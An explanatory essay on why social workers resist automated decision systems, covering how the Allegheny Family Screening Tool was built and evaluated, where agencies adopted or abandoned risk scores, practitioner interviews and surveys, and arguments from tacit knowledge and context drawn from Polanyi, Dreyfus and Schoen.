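# Why Frontline Social Workers Oppose Automated Decision Systems: Context, Tacit Knowledge and the Limits of Models

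## How social workers decide, and what the decision systems do

Social workers help people who cannot safely manage on their own, including children at risk of abuse or neglect, disabled adults, frail older people, refugees, and people with mental illness or an addiction. England had 99,191 registered social workers in 2021 (Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues, 2024, *Reimagining AI in Social Work*). Most UK social workers work for local authorities, either in adult care or with children and families, while county and state agencies do the corresponding work in the United States. Much of their work is practical help, but they also make decisions that can change a family's life, and over the past two decades agencies have introduced software to inform those decisions. An automated decision system is software that scores or ranks cases, or recommends what to do about them. Many social workers reject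 these systems, mainly because they think a case makes sense only in its context and no model can capture that context. Most research on the dispute concerns child protection in the United States and the United Kingdom, and much of it concerns one tool in one Pennsylvania county.

### The decisions

Researchers have paid most attention to the screening of referrals. A referral is a report to child protection services that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child. When a teacher or neighbour, for example, makes a referral, agency staff decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in" the referral) or not ("screen it out").

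In Allegheny County, which contains Pittsburgh, the law requires staff to investigate every call that alleges physical or sexual abuse, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported. The other calls, about matters such as poor hygiene or inadequate housing, are "general protective services" referrals, which the county may investigate or dismiss. They made up 79 percent of referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

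*Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes the decision process at Allegheny County's hotline, drawing on interviews with twelve call screeners and supervisors. The call screener records the allegation, checks public records and gathers the family's history, then generates a risk score and recommends an outcome. A supervisor reads the report, the score and the recommendation and makes the final choice. If there is too little evidence to decide, the supervisor can ask the screener for more, for instance by calling back the person who made the report. The decision is made before an investigator visits the home, and the office makes more than 80 a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Erin Dalton, the department's director, has said that workers make these decisions with "incredibly imperfect information" (National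 Criminal Justice Association, *Child welfare and AI debate mirrors criminal system's struggle*).

Before the county had a scoring tool, staff could look up family records, but the department says they didn't have time to review them all and that decisions varied between screeners. It also reports that nearly half of the lowest-risk families were investigated, while a quarter of the highest-risk families were not. These risk levels presumably come from the model's own ranking, so the figures show how much staff and the model disagreed but can't by themselves establish which was right.

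English authorities have "front door" teams for the same purpose. *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a Supporting Families post on a UK government blog, describes an imaginary team member, Molly, who takes calls under intense time pressure and with incomplete information.

Once a supervisor screens a referral in, a caseworker visits the home and talks to the family. The caseworker may then close the matter, open a case for continuing services, or seek the child's removal, which requires a judge's order. Caseworkers have more time than call screeners and see things that no caller could report. In Allegheny, they never see the risk score, so the score can affect which families get a visit but does not directly affect the decisions that follow.

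In adult social care, the central decision is instead how much help to pay for. A social worker assesses a disabled or older person's needs using a set list of questions, and in many places software turns the answers into a suggested budget. Wassall and colleagues, who interviewed thirteen UK social work professionals, heard that workers who disagree with the likely result may enter whatever answers will produce the budget they think is right. This gets the client a workable outcome but leaves the authority with false data.

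### How a risk score is made

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since August 2016, is the best documented example. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* how they built its second version, which went live in late 2018.

The model's developers began with 82,211 records, each pairing one child with one referral made between April 2010 and July 2014. They followed every child until July 2016, at least two years after the referral. They fitted the model only to the 45,801 records in which the agency had screened the child in, so families the agency did not investigate contributed nothing to the formula.

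Next they turned each record into numbers. The county links birth records with data from its child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health systems, and the team derived 451 variables from them. Some are counts, such as the child's referrals in the past 90 days or the months a parent spent in the county jail in the past year. Others are 1 for yes and 0 for no, such as whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth, or whether the referral came in during the morning. The allegation is also recorded this way, as a 1 under a heading such as "neglect" or "truancy", without the caller's own words.

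The team then had to choose a recorded event for the tool to predict, and chose the child's removal from home within two years of the referral. The first version also predicted whether someone would refer the child again. The team dropped that prediction because repeated calls can reflect a custody dispute, and because Black children are especially over-represented among referrals. Allegheny County's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". That description is looser than what the model predicts, because removal is a decision by the authorities. The developers concede that true rates of maltreatment are nearly impossible to establish. As a partial check, they matched the scores to hospital records and found that children on high-risk referrals had about 1.7 times the odds of a later hospital visit for injury.

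Fitting the model means finding how much weight each variable should carry. The team randomly assigned about 70 percent of the records to this task and held back the rest for testing. They used LASSO, a form of regression that adds up the variables, each multiplied by its weight:

*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a coded fact about the case and each *b* is its weight. LASSO penalises large weights, so variables that add little to the prediction get a weight of exactly zero and drop out. This left 126 of the 451 variables.

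In the last step, the team turned the predictions into scores by ranking all the records by predicted chance of removal and dividing the ranking into twenty equal bands. A score of 20 means that a child is in the top 5 percent. In the test data, around 55 percent of referrals scored 20 ended in removal within two years. When a referral involves several children, the call screener sees only the highest score among them.

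Such rankings are usually judged by their AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. Tossing a coin would give 50 percent and a perfect ranking 100. The second version of the Allegheny tool reached 76 percent, so it put roughly one such pair in four in the wrong order. Its AUC was somewhat lower for Black children (74 percent) than for others (77 percent). The first version had a published AUC of 77 to 78 percent, which the developers later called overstated because some children in the test data were siblings of children whose records had been used to fit the formula.

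An AUC measures how well a tool ranks referrals by risk, but a supervisor would also want to know how many flagged families go on to the predicted outcome. In the test data, the tool would have flagged about a quarter of referrals as high-risk. Somewhat under half of those ended in a removal within two years, a good deal higher than the rate among the other referrals, but many flagged families kept their children. The flagged referrals included only a little over half of all those that ended in a removal.

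For most referrals, staff see a number on a bar that runs from green to red, but the display changes at the extremes. Under the county's 2024 rules, if a referral scores 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the words "high-risk protocol" replace the number and the software sets the decision to screen-in. If it scores 1 to 12 and all the children are seven or older, the software sets the decision to screen-out. Workers call scores of 18 and above the "mandatory" screen-in range, but supervisors can override either decision, though they must give a written reason to override a high-risk screen-in. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff accepted 61 percent of the tool's automatic screen-ins.

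### Scores, checklists and language models

Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* (2024) defines automated decision systems as computer systems that help or replace human decision making. In social work they nearly always help, so "automated" usually means that software scores the case or recommends a course of action and a person makes the decision. In the Supporting Families post, Thea Snow imagined four things that Molly might do with a low score. She could weigh it against her expertise, weigh it against a bias such as the memory of a recent tragedy, ignore it, or defer to it despite her misgivings. An agency would record a human decision in all four cases, however much the score had influenced it.

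The systems differ in where their information comes from, which affects how much a worker can influence the result. The Allegheny tool draws on existing records, so the screener answers no questions about the family's risk and has little to adjust. With a checklist, the worker supplies the answers and a fixed rule converts them into a risk level or a sum of money. The worker's judgement enters through those answers, but so do errors and, as in adult care, tactical answers. About two thirds of states use some version of Structured Decision Making, the most common checklist in American child protection. Agencies have also tried software that recommends placements for children or matches them with foster parents, but this is less common in the literature. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) examined 50 publications, of which 28 dealt with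 predicting future maltreatment, 15 with placements and two with matching.

Language-model tools are more recent and produce text, such as a transcript of a visit, a draft assessment or a summary of a long file. In England they are now used more widely than the other systems. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey that 110 of 151 authorities answered. Of those that answered, 79 percent used some form of AI in children's services. Among these users, 95 percent used Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, and 53 percent used Magic Notes, a social work product that records conversations and drafts the notes. Neither gives a family a score, but both affect the case notes that the next worker will read when making a decision.

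### Where agencies use risk scores, and where they gave them up

After Allegheny, similar screening tools went into use in Los Angeles County and in Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado. Illinois, however, dropped Rapid Safety Feedback, a commercial package that flags children at high risk, after being billed $366,000. The vendors had refused to disclose what went into its formula, and the software had not flagged the cases of some children who died. Child Protection Resource's *Garbage In*, which quotes the press coverage, lists five other states that were using the package at the time. Oregon halted its algorithm over concerns about its effect on Black families, and California abandoned plans for a statewide tool partly for the same reason. Allegheny has kept its tool, although according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023), federal civil rights lawyers had been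 asking about its design and about how such tools might disadvantage disabled people.

In England, 53 of 152 local authorities were using predictive tools in 2018, according to the most often quoted figure, which comes from Dencik, Hintz and colleagues' *Data Scores as Governance* (2018). That figure covers predictive analytics in any part of a council's work. Far fewer councils were scoring children. Privacy International's *English councils adopt predictive analytics to prevent child abuse* counted at least five in September 2018 that had built or were building systems aimed at preventing child abuse, with data on at least 377,000 people.

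There is no equally simple number for today. In the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), 20 percent of responding councils were using or exploring predictive AI for any purpose, against 83 percent for generative AI. In the association's 2026 survey of children's services, 11 of 110 authorities rated themselves at a maturity level where predictive or prescriptive analytics support decisions, and one listed Xantura, the company behind several of the 2018 systems, among its data systems. These answers suggest that only a minority of authorities in England now score children, but they are self-reported, and the government has little better evidence. When the Department for Education opened its call for evidence, *AI & technology in children's social care* (2026), in March, it said it had "limited information" on how authorities were using AI.

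Hackney council, in London, stopped using its Xantura system after a public backlash and said that it had not brought the expected benefits. In Bristol, the city council and the local police began scoring children in 2016 for their risk of sexual exploitation, and later for criminal exploitation too, and social workers used the scores to decide whom to help first. In *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess report that the police wanted one model for all five council areas in their territory but could not obtain the other councils' data, so they used only police records. Staff noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the lists. By June 2023 the council had given up both models as "not fit for operational use", and outside reviewers who wanted to test them could not find the source code. The council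 now scores young people only for the risk of being out of education, work and training after they leave school.

In February 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced that it would use machine learning to identify at-risk children for early help. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* describes the plan as closely similar to the one Bristol abandoned.

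## What practitioners say against these systems, and how widely they agree

Wassall and colleagues interviewed thirteen UK social work professionals in February and March 2023, and none of them wanted software to help decide cases. The interviews lasted about an hour each and covered technology of every kind, so the participants were not reacting to one bad product. Several had hopes for AI elsewhere in their work, but all agreed that the stakes were too high for anyone but a person to decide cases. They gave five reasons.

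### The five objections

Some practitioners believed on principle that people should make these decisions. One social worker described "how horrible it can feel" to think that a machine is making decisions about you. A more accurate machine would not relieve that worry, because it concerns the client's experience. Few of the tools in use make decisions by themselves, so the objection is strongest when a busy worker simply accepts the score.

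Wassall and colleagues give most weight to another reason, that a case depends on context and nuance that software cannot capture. One interviewee said that an assessment draws on things that are hard to capture, "like the feel of when you go into a house". The interviewee was describing tacit knowledge, which a person has and uses but cannot fully put into words. In an example from adult care, handing a relative's care to outsiders often counts as a family failure in the Bangladeshi community, and a social worker will allow for that when arranging help. A record showing only that the family had declined home care would look the same as the record of a family that didn't need any.

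The third objection is that what goes on file depends on individual workers and their subjective judgements. One interviewee feared that anything nobody had managed to write down would be lost. Wassall and colleagues point out that the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, took this problem seriously in a 2016 report. The team accepted that each case is probably a unique combination of factors, but still thought that software could give social workers supplementary information, such as the likely outcomes of different cases.

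A fourth objection, made by one interviewee, was that the tools address the wrong problem. Big decisions, such as whether to open a child protection investigation, are already shared with a manager or taken jointly with health services and the police. The interviewee found small everyday decisions harder, and nobody was offering help with those.

The last complaint was that decision systems had already arrived "by stealth". The example was the budget software in adult care, which local authorities had used for years, yet the interviewee did not know where the formula came from or who had decided how much each answer counted.

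Several interviewees raised the objections about context and thin data, but the objections about the wrong problem and about stealth came from one person each.

### What they would rather have

None of the thirteen favoured automating direct care, but they had many other ideas for AI, and six suggested using it to find services. One described looking for a counsellor who works with 11-year-old boys affected by domestic violence and takes referrals from the right borough. Such a search can end on an obscure web page or with a service that does not cover the area. Another had built a shared spreadsheet of local resources for the team but had to let it go out of date.

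Opinion was more divided on other uses. Some wanted software to sort incoming enquiries, but nearly half of the frontline workers doubted that the software would be accurate enough. One interviewee thought automatic transcription would save hours of work a week, and another welcomed it because the field badly needs systematic data. Two others worried that families would talk less freely if a machine transcribed every word, and that workers would miss the casual remarks that often turn out to matter.

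Two of the ideas come close to what the interviewees said they opposed. One was sorting enquiries, which involves judging whose need comes first. The other was one person's wish to learn statistically from past cases what makes an older person's move to a new home successful, for instance whether having a pet makes a difference. The interviewees seem to have accepted prediction as a way for a service to learn, but objected to it when it was applied to the person in front of them.

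Wassall and colleagues propose a way to make the budget software less objectionable. A worker who disagreed with the suggested figure could enter the budget the client needs and justify it, and the authority could use those entries to correct the formula. This would put on record the judgement that some workers now hide in adjusted answers.

### How much thirteen interviews can show

The interviewees were recruited through the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), a professional body with more than 22,000 members. Its head of policy and research approached sixteen people, nine of whom agreed, and four more answered an advertisement in a members' bulletin. Five of the thirteen were frontline workers, five worked in policy and three were academics.

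Even a random sample of this size would leave room for dissent in the profession. If 79 percent of the profession opposed decision systems, thirteen people picked at random would all oppose them about one time in twenty. Five frontline workers picked at random would all oppose them about as often if only 55 percent of frontline workers did. The sample was not random, and Wassall and colleagues concede that it may not represent the whole sector, though they see no reason why it should lean in this direction. People who volunteer to talk about AI probably have stronger views on it than most of their colleagues.

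Four of the five frontline workers had encountered little AI in their daily work, so they were mostly judging systems they had not used. One interviewee had become "a bit more open" to technology since leaving practice for a doctorate.

The interviewees did know bad software well. One recalled a national child protection system from around 2010 that was designed without any social workers and failed because it did not address the problem they had. Others described managers who had oversold one product after another. Wassall and colleagues think this history explains much of the general suspicion. It explains the unanimous view on decisions less convincingly, because the same people were keen on AI that would find services or cut paperwork.

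### Workers who use scoring tools

People who work with scoring tools every day can say more exactly what the tools miss. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues report on fieldwork from August 2019 to March 2020 at an American child welfare agency, a private non-profit that the state pays to serve about 900 families and 1,300 children. The lead researcher sat in on 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff, most of them experienced supervisors and consultants. A follow-up, Saxena and Guha's *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), identifies the state as Wisconsin and adds more observation, but the job titles and years of service suggest that its 20 interviewees are the same people.

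Staff complained most about a checklist called CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths). A caseworker rates a foster child's needs and behaviour over the past 30 days, and a formula turns the ratings into recommended services, a level of foster care and a rate of pay for the foster parents. One consultant described a child who became severely ill every year around the holidays and then needed care day and night, so a foster parent had to give up work. The child was well when the caseworker filled in the form, which had no place to record a predictable crisis.

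Another checklist screens for sex trafficking, and three lower-level warning signs are enough to require a referral to a specialist unit. One team had known a 12-year-old boy for years and put his behaviour down to earlier sexual trauma, but it still had to refer him.

Missing context of this kind came up as a reason for distrust in 14 of the 20 interviews. The researchers also noted it in 10 of 15 planning meetings and 30 of 40 later case consultations, so people did not raise it only when an interviewer asked. Staff had another grievance that more context on the form would not have resolved. Because CANS sets foster parents' pay, their pay falls when the child in their care improves, and 18 of the 20 interviewees acknowledged that caseworkers adjusted the scores to prevent this.

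Staff also differed over which context was missing. A therapist told Saxena and Guha that children often behave worse when therapy begins to work, so a worsening score may be a sign of progress. The caseworkers had not known this, and objected instead that the checklist ignores underlying trauma.

The same staff liked a different scoring tool, 7ei ("seven essential ingredients"), which the agency had developed itself. A team scores seven areas of a child's and carer's life, such as relationships and the child's sense of purpose, then works out a plan. Of the 20 interviewees, 17 valued it, and one case manager liked that it guides the thinking "but doesn't tell me what to do". The agency had also provided training and specialist supervision, which no doubt helped. Saxena and colleagues class 7ei as an algorithm, but it works more like a meeting agenda, so its popularity is weak evidence that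 staff would welcome a predictive model. It does show that they did not object to scoring a family's situation.

Not all agency staff resist these systems. A programme director said that newly qualified recruits were "happy to trust the machine to just get through the day".

None of the Wisconsin checklists is a risk score calculated from records, like Allegheny's. *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 caseworkers, supervisors and leaders at two county agencies where staff used a predictive tool to screen referrals. Supervisors brought up the prediction in a team meeting, and the team compared it with the referral and the family's history and sometimes decided against it. Staff, especially supervisors, valued the tool as extra information and a source of accountability. Their complaints were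 practical. The prediction could conflict with the content of the referral or with legal requirements, and staff had trouble understanding it and fitting it into a group discussion. The researchers checked their findings in focus groups that included the tool's developers and evaluators, which may have softened the criticism. But researchers who studied transcripts of screening meetings in Colorado also found no principled resistance.

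On this evidence, people commonly complain about missing context whether or not they use these tools, while outright refusal comes mainly from people who have not used a risk score. Familiarity may have reduced the opposition, and those who objected most may have moved to other jobs before any researcher arrived.

### Surveys and professional bodies

Larger surveys have appeared since late 2025, but they mostly cover AI in general. Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,179 American social workers between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice*. Nearly two thirds used AI in their current job, mainly for letters, reports and clinical notes. Only 4.2 percent reported using predictive analytics for risk assessment.

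That low figure does not measure opposition, because more than half of the respondents were clinical social workers or psychotherapists, whose employers have little reason to score referrals, and nobody can use a tool that their agency hasn't bought. Respondents wanted AI to support professional judgement, not replace it, and overreliance on automated decisions was among their most frequent worries. This position is milder than the one Wassall and colleagues heard, since it leaves room for a score that a worker may disregard.

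Two thirds of respondents chose ethical guidelines, stronger protection for clients and more training when asked what they needed most, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Moritz Center for Societal Impact releases full findings from national AI survey* (2026). The National Association of Social Workers (NASW), the professional body that helped to run the survey, interpreted this as "not resistance to change" but a wish for leadership, and it is planning guidance on how its code of ethics applies to AI (NASW, 2026). This interpretation suits the association, which would provide that leadership, but the answers do support it.

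A British survey gives a similar picture. It was part of research commissioned by the regulator, Social Work England, and covered 155 social workers. Social Work Today reported that 83 percent of them thought AI could reduce administrative work and 70 percent saw at least as many benefits as risks. Social Work England's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, which summarises the project's literature review, lists support for decisions and for risk assessments among the possible advantages. The regulator was reporting the literature and did not recommend any tool, but it has evidently not ruled out what the thirteen interviewees rejected.

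BASW's annual survey suggests that AI is not a main concern for most members. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 1,123 social workers, educators and students responded, half of them working with children and families. Of these, 74 percent named the funding of social care as one of the profession's biggest challenges, and 58 percent could not finish their work within their contracted hours (BASW, 2026). AI does not appear among the twelve key findings. The findings depend on the questions asked, so this is weak evidence about attitudes, but the figure on hours helps explain why social workers welcome anything that shortens the paperwork.

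Now that many social workers have AI transcription software, the dispute has spread to the text it produces. BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* (2026) covers a think tank's research on these tools, in which workers gave mixed reports. Some noted that being recorded can be hard on people with bad memories of police interviews. The think tank asked regulators and local authorities for clear guidance on who is accountable.

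### Benefit decisions in Sweden and Estonia

After the Swedish town of Kungsbacka introduced the "Trelleborg model" in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020). Some came back, but most left for good. The model came from Trelleborg, which had automated part of its decisions on social assistance, the last-resort payment for people who cannot support themselves. A caseworker there meets each new applicant, but people must reapply every month, and software decides about one in three renewals, those in which little has changed.

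Automated decisions were only part of the reason they resigned, since Kungsbacka had still not fully automated any by early 2020. A local union representative gave two reasons for the protest: the automated part of the model might be illegal, and the model moved responsibility for social assistance from the social services department to the department of work. Caseworkers feared that an office focused on getting people into jobs would overlook other parts of their lives, including their children's welfare.

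Sweden's Health and Social Care Inspectorate (IVO, 2020) examined thirteen case files after residents complained, and found much of what practitioners had feared. Six files contained no assessment of the person's situation. Six of the households had children, and none of their files covered what the children needed. Two files mentioned violence but contained no record of any follow-up. Applicants usually did not meet the official who decided their claim.

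Thirteen files are too few to describe a whole town, and some of the neglect was older than the new model, since four of the files relied on assessments made between 2009 and 2014. The case is instructive because people, not software, made these decisions. The officials lacked context because of how the town had divided up the work.

The Swedish union also made a complaint similar to the British one about stealth. Its chief economist, Simon Vinge, asked Trelleborg in June 2018 how the software reached its decisions, and took the matter to the parliamentary ombudsman in September 2019. The town sent him some screenshots and a flow chart, but he still could not tell from them what leads to a refusal.

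Other officials who handle benefits are much more comfortable with automation. Huynh's master's thesis, *Front-Line Public Servants’ Values and Perceptions of Process Automation in Administrative Decision-Making* (2025), draws on ten interviews in Estonia and two in Denmark. Interviewees who worked on benefits liked the automation they had and were open to more, provided that a person kept oversight. They thought it was faster, less prone to error, and fairer because it applies the same rules to everyone. Those who worked in social services wanted automation to stay at its present low level. They feared losing their discretion and their contact with clients, and doubted that software could interpret a complicated life or a client's non-verbal cues.

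The sample was small and included managers, and Huynh sent more than 900 emails to recruit it. Still, the difference between the two groups matches the kind of decision each group makes. A benefits officer checks income or residence against fixed criteria, using data the state already holds, while a social worker has to find out what the problem is.

Swedish social assistance is a benefit too, but the law originally treated it more like a social service. Lupita Svensson, a social work researcher at Lund University, told AlgorithmWatch that the law had given social workers wide discretion and had not allowed them to generalise. She said decisions had nonetheless moved from individual assessment towards general rules over the previous twenty years.

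## The argument from context and tacit knowledge

The complaint that a score leaves out the context has a long theoretical history, most of it older than the scores. Philosophers and social scientists built the argument between the 1960s and the 1980s, mainly against procedure manuals, checklists and the idea that professional skill is applied science. Few of them had in mind a formula fitted to thousands of past cases, so it takes some work to see how far their reasoning applies to one. It also matters which claim a critic is making, because "context" covers at least five:

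- Some facts about a family never reach the file.
- Workers notice some things that they cannot put into words.
- Some facts do reach the file, but their meaning depends on the rest of the case.
- Every case is unique.
- What becomes of a family depends on what the worker and the family do next.

Any of these claims could be true even if the others were false. A claim might also show either that current records have gaps, which better records would fill, or that no model could ever capture the matter. Critics often offer evidence of a gap and conclude that it can never be filled.

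### An invented home visit

Suppose a school reports that Sam, aged seven, has missed eleven days this term and falls asleep in class. Ruth, a social worker, visits the flat where he lives with his mother, Dee, and Dee's partner, Carl. The kitchen is tidy and has food in it. While Ruth and Dee are talking, a neighbour lets herself in with her own key, puts a pan of soup on the stove and asks Sam about his spelling test.

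There is a bolt at the top of the front door, out of Sam's reach. Ruth wonders whether someone is locking him in. Dee says that he sleepwalks and got as far as the stairwell in October, which would also explain his tiredness. He has missed school because Dee's mother is dying in a hospital two hours away and they visit her on Fridays.

Then Carl comes home. Sam doesn't flinch or say anything, but the room feels different to Ruth, and she cannot say what changed. She had meant to ask Carl about the bolt, but instead she asks Sam to show her his drawings. On her way out, she asks Dee whether she can talk to Sam at school on Thursday. Dee hesitates, then agrees.

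Ruth has twenty minutes to write this up. Her note covers the clean kitchen, the food, the bolt and the reason Dee gave for it, the grandmother's illness and the plan for Thursday. It describes Sam as "quiet" when Carl arrived. It leaves out the neighbour and Ruth's unease. A formula that takes its variables from coded records, as the Allegheny tool does, would have even less information. It might have the family's earlier referrals, any jail or mental health records of the adults, and a 1 under "truancy".

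### Facts that never reach the file

The neighbour may be the best news in the case, since she seems to see Sam often and has a key. Ruth left her out because she was short of time and the form had no heading for neighbours. The *Munro Review* (2011), Professor Eileen Munro's report for the UK government on child protection in England, treats such gaps as normal, observing that anyone who talks to a social worker soon realises "how little of the thinking and action gets recorded". Munro partly blamed earlier reforms, which had given workers detailed forms about what to collect and how fast, and had encouraged a belief that the important part of the job happens at a computer.

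This argument is about what gets recorded. The worker could have written down the details about the neighbour, and a heading for "other adults who see the child regularly" would have prompted it. Automatic transcription would have captured her question about the spelling test, though probably not the soup. Better recording can greatly narrow the gap between what workers know and what the records contain, but it can't close it, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter and writing takes time away from families.

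The claim is also stronger for caseworkers who have visited a home than for call screeners. After a visit, a caseworker knows a great deal that no database holds, and so has a strong reason to distrust a score that contradicts what they saw. A screener decides before anyone at the agency has seen the home. The screener has the caller's words and tone of voice, which the Allegheny formula lacks, but the formula uses linked records that screeners had no time to read.

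### What a worker knows but cannot say

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from physical skills. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but usually cannot explain how. Polanyi thought this was because we focus on a whole, such as the ride, and rely on our awareness of its parts, such as small muscle movements, without focusing on them. If we turn our attention to the parts, we perform worse, as when a player looks at the bat and misses the ball.

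He thought recognition worked the same way. We can see the mood in a face but can say only vaguely which signs we recognise it by. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but have to learn at the bedside what it looks like in a patient. The British police built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but the result was only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice, a man called Gold, and recognised him only from a film of him walking.

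If Ruth's unease when Carl came home is knowledge, it is knowledge of this kind. The UK government's review gives a very similar example, in which an experienced social worker meets a family and quickly senses how warm its members are with one another or how frightened a child is. Whittaker observed child protection practitioners for forty days in a council intake service and a National Health Service court assessment team, and interviewed 24 of them. Intuition and analysis interacted in their reasoning, but they relied mainly on emotionally informed intuition.

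Polanyi's argument doesn't rule out a model that could do what Ruth did. It concerns what a person can state, so it is a serious problem for any system that depends on experts stating their rules, but a model that learns from examples doesn't need those statements. Face recognition, Polanyi's own example, is now routine for software, and its developers had to supply photographs but no explanation of how people recognize faces. To learn Ruth's kind of unease, a model would need the sights and sounds of thousands of homes at such moments, and reliable findings about which of the children had reason to be afraid. No agency has that material, and most people would be appalled if one started to collect it. The obstacle is again a missing record, but this one would be far more expensive and intrusive to create than a new heading on a form.

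A simpler option is to record the worker's judgment without the clues behind it. Ruth cannot say what she noticed, but she can write "I think Sam is afraid of Carl", or rate her concern from one to five, and a formula can use the rating. She may also be able to identify some of the clues. Polanyi conceded that study can identify some of the parts of a skill, though he thought the result always incomplete. Munro, in a review for the UK government, was more hopeful, arguing that intuition need not stay unconscious and that a good supervisor can help a worker to work out the evidence behind a feeling. With some prompting, Ruth might remember that Sam put the lids back on his pens when he heard the key.

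Being unable to explain a judgement also doesn't show that it is right. Munro defends intuition but warns that it goes wrong in predictable ways, and that the feeling of certainty it brings makes people resist challenge. She had reached a similar view in a 1999 study of all 45 child abuse inquiry reports published in Britain between 1973 and 1994. According to Scaife, Munro concluded that the errors were "not random but predictable", and that professionals had based their assessments on a narrow range of evidence, favouring whatever was readily available. Ruth's feeling about Carl might be the most important observation of the visit, or it might come from something irrelevant, such as a dislike of his boots.

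### Facts that change their meaning

The words "bolt on front door" can support different conclusions depending on what else Ruth knows. On its own, a bolt that a child cannot reach suggests that someone is confining him. Once Ruth hears about the sleepwalking, it looks like a sensible precaution. If Sam turns out to be afraid of Carl, it becomes worrying again, because a boy who goes out to the stairwell at night may be awake and trying to leave.

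Polanyi held that the meaning of a part is its bearing on the whole, so concentrating on the part by itself destroys its meaning. The word "table", for example, loses its meaning when a person repeats it twenty times while attending to the sound. Reading people is especially vulnerable to this problem. In Research in Practice's *Improving reasoning skills*, a training film for social workers, Munro discusses the different ways people show emotion in a multicultural society. A child who falls silent when an adult walks in might be showing fear or good manners, depending on the home.

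The applied mathematician Stuart Dreyfus and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, treated sensitivity to context as the mark of expertise. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) summarises their model, which begins with a novice who learns features that can be recognised without any skill, and rules for acting on them. A beginner at chess learns to give each type of piece a fixed value and to capture more value than they lose. An opponent can exploit this by giving up a valuable piece to win a better position. With experience, players learn to recognise things that nobody can define exactly, such as a weakened king's side. Later they choose a plan to work out which features matter, then come to see what matters without choosing a plan, and finally see straight away what to do. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) adds a further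 stage, mastery.

A weighted sum of coded facts is rather like the novice's chess. If *x*₁ is 1 when there is a bolt, its weight *b*₁ goes into the total whatever else is true of the family. But a modeller can add a term for the combination. If *x*₂ is 1 when the child sleepwalks, the relevant part of the formula becomes

*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₁*x*₂

The bolt now adds *b*₁ for a child who doesn't sleepwalk and *b*₁ + *b*₃ for one who does. That sum is zero if *b*₃ equals −*b*₁. A model can therefore represent this kind of context if both facts are on file.

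The harder problem is the number of combinations. The Allegheny team had fewer than 46,000 records to fit its formula to, but its 451 variables form 101,475 possible pairs and more than 15 million possible groups of three. Some models, such as decision trees and neural networks, find useful combinations without anyone listing them, but they too need past cases in which the combination occurred. I expect few agencies have many cases that combine a sleepwalker, a bolted door and a newly arrived stepfather.

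Dreyfus's own account of expertise also gives the critics less support than they might hope. It contrasts a computer that follows programmed rules with an expert who acts "without recourse to rules". But the expert learns to do this from examples. Dreyfus cites an estimate that a top chess player can distinguish roughly 100,000 types of position, and describes a brain that gradually sorts similar situations into finer classes, each with its own response. A trained neural network does something similar, and programs that learned chess by playing against themselves now beat every grandmaster.

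Dreyfus also believed that learners had to be emotionally involved, feeling joy at success and remorse at mistakes, or they would never get beyond competence. The chess programs got beyond it without emotion, but chess is an easy case because the whole board is in view, the rules never change, and the player soon finds out who won.

### Unique cases

In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, Schoen (1983) attacked the view that professionals solve problems by applying scientific theory and technique. To apply a technique, a practitioner has to match its categories to the situation. A doctor who recognises measles knows what to do next, but a case that "is not in the books" fits no category. Schoen contrasted the high ground, where technique works, with a "swampy lowland" of confusing problems that matter most to people.

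Schoen also pointed out that someone has to decide what the problem is before anyone can solve it. Ruth could be dealing with neglect, poor attendance, a family in grief or a man whom a child fears. The developers of a risk score have already made that decision by choosing an event to predict, such as removal within two years.

No other family will share every detail of Sam's, but every driver is unique too, and insurers still predict accidents well enough to set premiums. Uniqueness prevents prediction only if families differ in the respects that determine the outcome, which data can test. If they always did, a formula would rank new cases no better than chance. The Allegheny tool ranked about three in four pairs of cases correctly, so the claim that every family is too different to predict is false for that outcome. The tool made enough errors that a milder claim could still be true, namely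 that some families are unlike any in the data.

The sweeping version would also undermine the worker. The sociologist Wilbert Moore, whom Schoen quotes as a defender of the technical view, argued that if professional problems were unique in every respect, any solution would be an accident and owe nothing to expertise. The UK government's review describes intuitive expertise as pattern recognition built up from experience. The bolt alarmed Ruth because she had seen or heard about others. If past cases are no guide to Sam, Ruth's experience is no guide either, and she has seen far fewer cases than the model's developers had on file.

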